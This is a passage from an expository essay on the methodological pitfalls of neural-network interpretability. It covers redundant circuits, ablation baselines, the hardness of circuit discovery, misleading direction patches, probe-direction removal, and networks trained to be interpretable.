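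### Many circuits for one task

Even strong evidence that a circuit performs a task doesn't show that it is the only circuit that can. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on a copying task, in which the model reads a random list of words, then the beginning of the list again, and has to continue it. They used five kinds of list: rare words, common words, words of two intermediate frequencies, and a mixture. For each model and kind of list, they extracted a circuit three times, using new lists each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

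The extraction program tests each connection between heads and feed-forward blocks by replacing the value it carries with the value from a scrambled list. If the model's output hardly changes, the program discards the connection. The circuits that remained for different word frequencies differed, and those for rare words were usually larger. This does not show that a network copies rare and common words in different ways, because in the largest model even two circuits for the same frequency shared only about 39 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 37 per cent for different frequencies.

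Redundancy can explain this. Suppose copying needs a component C and either A or B. If the program tests A first, removing A has no effect, so the program discards it and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A. Both circuits work, and removing either from the full network stops the copying because both include C. In the same way, removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

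Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between circuits mattered. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on words from the condition that the added connections came from, and by 73 points on other words. Connections supposedly specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

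Tests of a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Many researchers keep every connection that leaves a selected component, not only those in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Testing a claim about a few heads this way also tests many connections that the claim leaves out.

These results would mean little if the tests could not detect real specialization, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

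The conclusion that rare and common words share a mechanism applies to copying and, in a smaller replication, to subject-verb agreement. It concerns only connections between whole heads and feed-forward blocks, so a head might still use different features for rare words than for common ones.

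## Whether complete access to a network removes the old causes of error

A researcher can read and change every weight and activation in a neural network. She can also damage the network, restore it exactly and damage it again, which allowed Bayat Makou and colleagues to extract 75 circuits from five models. Flourens, Broca and the chemists who pressed juice from yeast had nothing like this access, so we might expect their mistakes to disappear from research on networks.

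Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to study networks neuron by neuron, made the optimists' case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They know the strength of every connection, whereas *Visualizing Weights* points out that mapping a brain's wiring doesn't show neuroscientists whether a connection excites or inhibits. Network researchers can also remove one neuron or edit a single weight. Different groups can study the same network, so one group can check another's claim that a neuron detects cars. Image networks also reuse each neuron across the whole picture, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of one such network, InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million in the human area V1, so a person can look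 at each one in the network.

Olah also has a way to separate correlation from cause. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, an ear or just fur. To find out which, he starts from random noise and gradually changes the image to make the neuron respond more strongly. If a complete head appears, the neuron probably detects heads. He cautions that the method needs extra constraints on the image, which can affect what appears.

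The table lists the main causes of the historical errors.

| Cause of error | Historical example | Does complete access remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled damage | swelling and infection in Flourens's pigeons | mostly |
| Few subjects | Broca's first two patients | yes, for questions about one network |
| Unseen intermediates | sugar phosphates in yeast | researchers can see them but may not understand them |
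| Coarse measures of behaviour | Lashley's counts of errors in mazes | no |
| A wrong list of functions | Gall's 27 faculties | no |
| Redundancy | blinded rats that still learned the maze | only if researchers test the right combinations |
| More than one adequate explanation | Castle's selection experiments | no |

### Clean damage and hidden symptoms

Ablating an attention head doesn't damage its neighbours, but the researcher has to decide what to put in its place. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. For example, a head might always contribute a number between 4.9 and 5.1, in a network whose later layers have adapted to receiving about 5. Setting the head to zero gives those layers an input they never received in training, so the model may fail even if it makes no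 use of the small variations. The researcher could instead use the head's average, its value on another input, or the constant that harms the model least, but these may give different answers.

She doesn't have to wait for patients, because she can run the same test on thousands of sentences. But if her claim is about language models in general, she has still tested only one subject. In LLaDA, for instance, Park and Jo's edits worked best at the locations that tracing identified, but this wasn't true in Dream. She can also see every intermediate value, but a list of 768 numbers comes without labels, and researchers disagree about how to divide it into features.

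Complete access to a network doesn't help a researcher who tests the wrong behaviour. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations of language models that makes them express distress when researchers strengthen it. Removing the direction had no visible effect in 24 of 25 models, but the models had hardly expressed distress to begin with. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that AI has no feelings, so there was little distress for the removal to reduce. The test would also miss any effects of the direction that don't show in a model's text.

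### A chip that engineers understand completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a fully known system, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so a computer could simulate the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

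They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture:

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers. If only one of the three games happens to use that circuit while starting up, the transistor will look specific to that game. Someone who knew nothing about computers might therefore conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors.

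The other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some true connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, on the other registers.

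Jonas and Kording studied a processor, not a brain, and could simulate only the start of each game. They thought that lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one. They had complete access but lacked a narrow task and a good list of functions. Interpretability researchers can at least choose the task, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they gave models only arithmetic.

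### How hard it is to find a circuit

Because of redundancy, a researcher has to test combinations of parts. A program that tests a thousand combinations per second would finish the 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small in about ten seconds and the 487,344 triples in about eight minutes, but groups of ten heads would take it some 24,000 years. Each of the 144 heads can be either in a circuit or out of it, so the number of possible circuits is

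2<sup>144</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>

and testing them all would take about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> years. This is for a small model, and it treats each head as indivisible.

A clever method would skip nearly all of these tests, but complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, can sometimes show that no such method works in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied it to networks made of plain layers of neurons, like those in a feed-forward block. One of their problems is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that many problems of this kind are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power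 of the network's size.

Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of the problems, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer, such as a circuit with at most ten more neurons than the smallest one. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* uses such results to argue against the belief that being able to see and change everything in a network is a shortcut to understanding it. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that the difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame many practical obstacles.

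These proofs concern the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case, and Bair and colleagues often needed only one or two hundred measurements to find heads that matter. Adolfi and colleagues think real networks are hard, partly because existing search programs give conflicting results. But the programs would also give conflicting results on a network with several working circuits, like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because several answers are correct.

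Some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. A researcher might accept a circuit that contains useless heads, as long as it works and she knows one head it can't do without. To find one, she can put the 144 heads in any order and look for a point in the list where removing one more head makes the model fail. Such a point must exist, because the model works with all the heads and fails with none. She starts by removing the first 72 heads. If the model still works, she searches the rest of the list, and if it fails, she searches the first 72. Each test halves the part left to search, so eight tests are enough. The heads that remain just before the failure form the circuit, and the next head in the list is one it can't do without. She can then predict one way to break the behaviour, but the circuit is a poor explanation if most of its heads do nothing.

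### Patches that point to the wrong place

A researcher who patches a whole component can't tell which part of its activity matters, so she may patch a single direction instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can identify one the model doesn't use.

Here is a simplified example. A component's activity consists of two numbers. The first depends on the input, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the model's answer, but it is 0 for both of the sentences she compares. Sentence A gives *a* = (2, 0) and sentence B gives *b* = (0, 0). The researcher runs the model on B and patches in A's activity along the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2), which lies halfway between the two numbers:

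patched activity = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*)*v* = (1, 1)

| | First number (ignored) | Second number (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 2 | 0 |
| Sentence B | 0 | 0 |
| B, with the whole activity from A | 2 | 0 |
| B, with only direction *v* from A | 1 | 1 |

The second number is now 1, so the model can answer as if it had read sentence A. She may conclude that the model stores the difference between the sentences along *v*, although her patch has activated a pathway that neither sentence uses.

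Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model, using sentences such as "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the correct next word is "Ann". A direction in one feed-forward block seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that an edit to a fact can work in the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

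Patching a direction can also succeed. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the running lists of numbers that does carry the position of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments. The example above suggests an easy first check: patch the whole component too. If only the single direction has an effect, the researcher should suspect that the patch itself created the signal.

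### Removing one direction

Researchers often train a probe, remove the direction it reads, and use the model's loss of accuracy to judge whether the model needs the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a second probe after the removal. In 58 of 60 runs, the second probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's, so the information was still there.

Jiang explains this with a network that writes the same value *y* in two places, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The network will then fail if it uses the first copy and be unaffected if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether it needs *y*.

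Jiang then removed direction after direction until no simple probe did better than chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. Jiang tested five network designs on two of the tasks: tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and tracking the result of successive rearrangements of three objects. Removing one direction reduced a network's advantage over guessing by at most about 5 per cent. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, removing the larger set reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent.

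In one run, no simple probe could read the information after the removal, but the network still solved the task. It either didn't need that layer's copy or kept the information in a form that such probes can't read, and Jiang acknowledges that the method can't rule out the latter. The method shows that the model needs certain directions, but not that it computes there.

Researchers still remove single directions to test whether a model needs them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise rewrite it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. Removing one direction left at most 15 per cent of this influence in 19 models, while removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent. This is strong evidence that the influence depends on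 that direction. If Jiang is right, the model may still have the information about its first answer, and a second probe could test for it.

### Several explanations of a tiny network

Researchers can search a small enough network exhaustively and still find more than one explanation of it. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched tiny networks trained on logical functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first listed the circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour and the ways to read each circuit as a logical procedure. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several readings. They then started from a procedure and listed the places in the network where it fits. Several procedures fitted the same network, and one procedure could fit it in several places.

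Some of this variety is only a matter of notation. A neuron that is active unless both inputs are false computes "A or B" if activity means true, and "neither A nor B" if inactivity means true. Either reading can predict every output, as long as the researcher interprets the next neuron's input the same way. The variety matters more when the circuits consist of different neurons, because a researcher who reports one circuit as the mechanism will wrongly expect the network to fail without it.

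Castle could decide between his two explanations by crossing his rats with wild ones. Méloux and colleagues had already run every test their definitions of an explanation required, so more data of the same kind could not help them. To get a single answer, they would need a stricter definition.

### Networks built to be understood

Unlike Castle, interpretability researchers can also build the system they study. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand, and Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial networks for this purpose in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Testing interpretability methods this way requires networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow circuits the researchers had designed, and used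 it to evaluate programs that search for circuits. Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea by testing autoencoders on artificial activations.

A method that fails such a test is unlikely to be reliable on a network that nobody understands. Passing is weaker evidence, because an ordinary network may solve its task in a way no human would have designed.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks simpler by training language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The forum post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* describes why such a limit could help. If one neuron represents trees, a neuron in the next layer needs only one connection to get that information, so the limit discourages spreading it over many neurons. Gao and colleagues removed everything that a model didn't need for a simple task,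 such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. They could often give a plain meaning to the remaining neurons and follow the few connections between them.

The hardness proofs don't rule out training networks that are easier to interpret, because they concern only the worst cases. But Gao and colleagues found that sparser models were less capable, although making the models larger improved the trade-off. They had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. A sparse model may also solve a task differently from the dense model people use, and Gao and colleagues reported only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.
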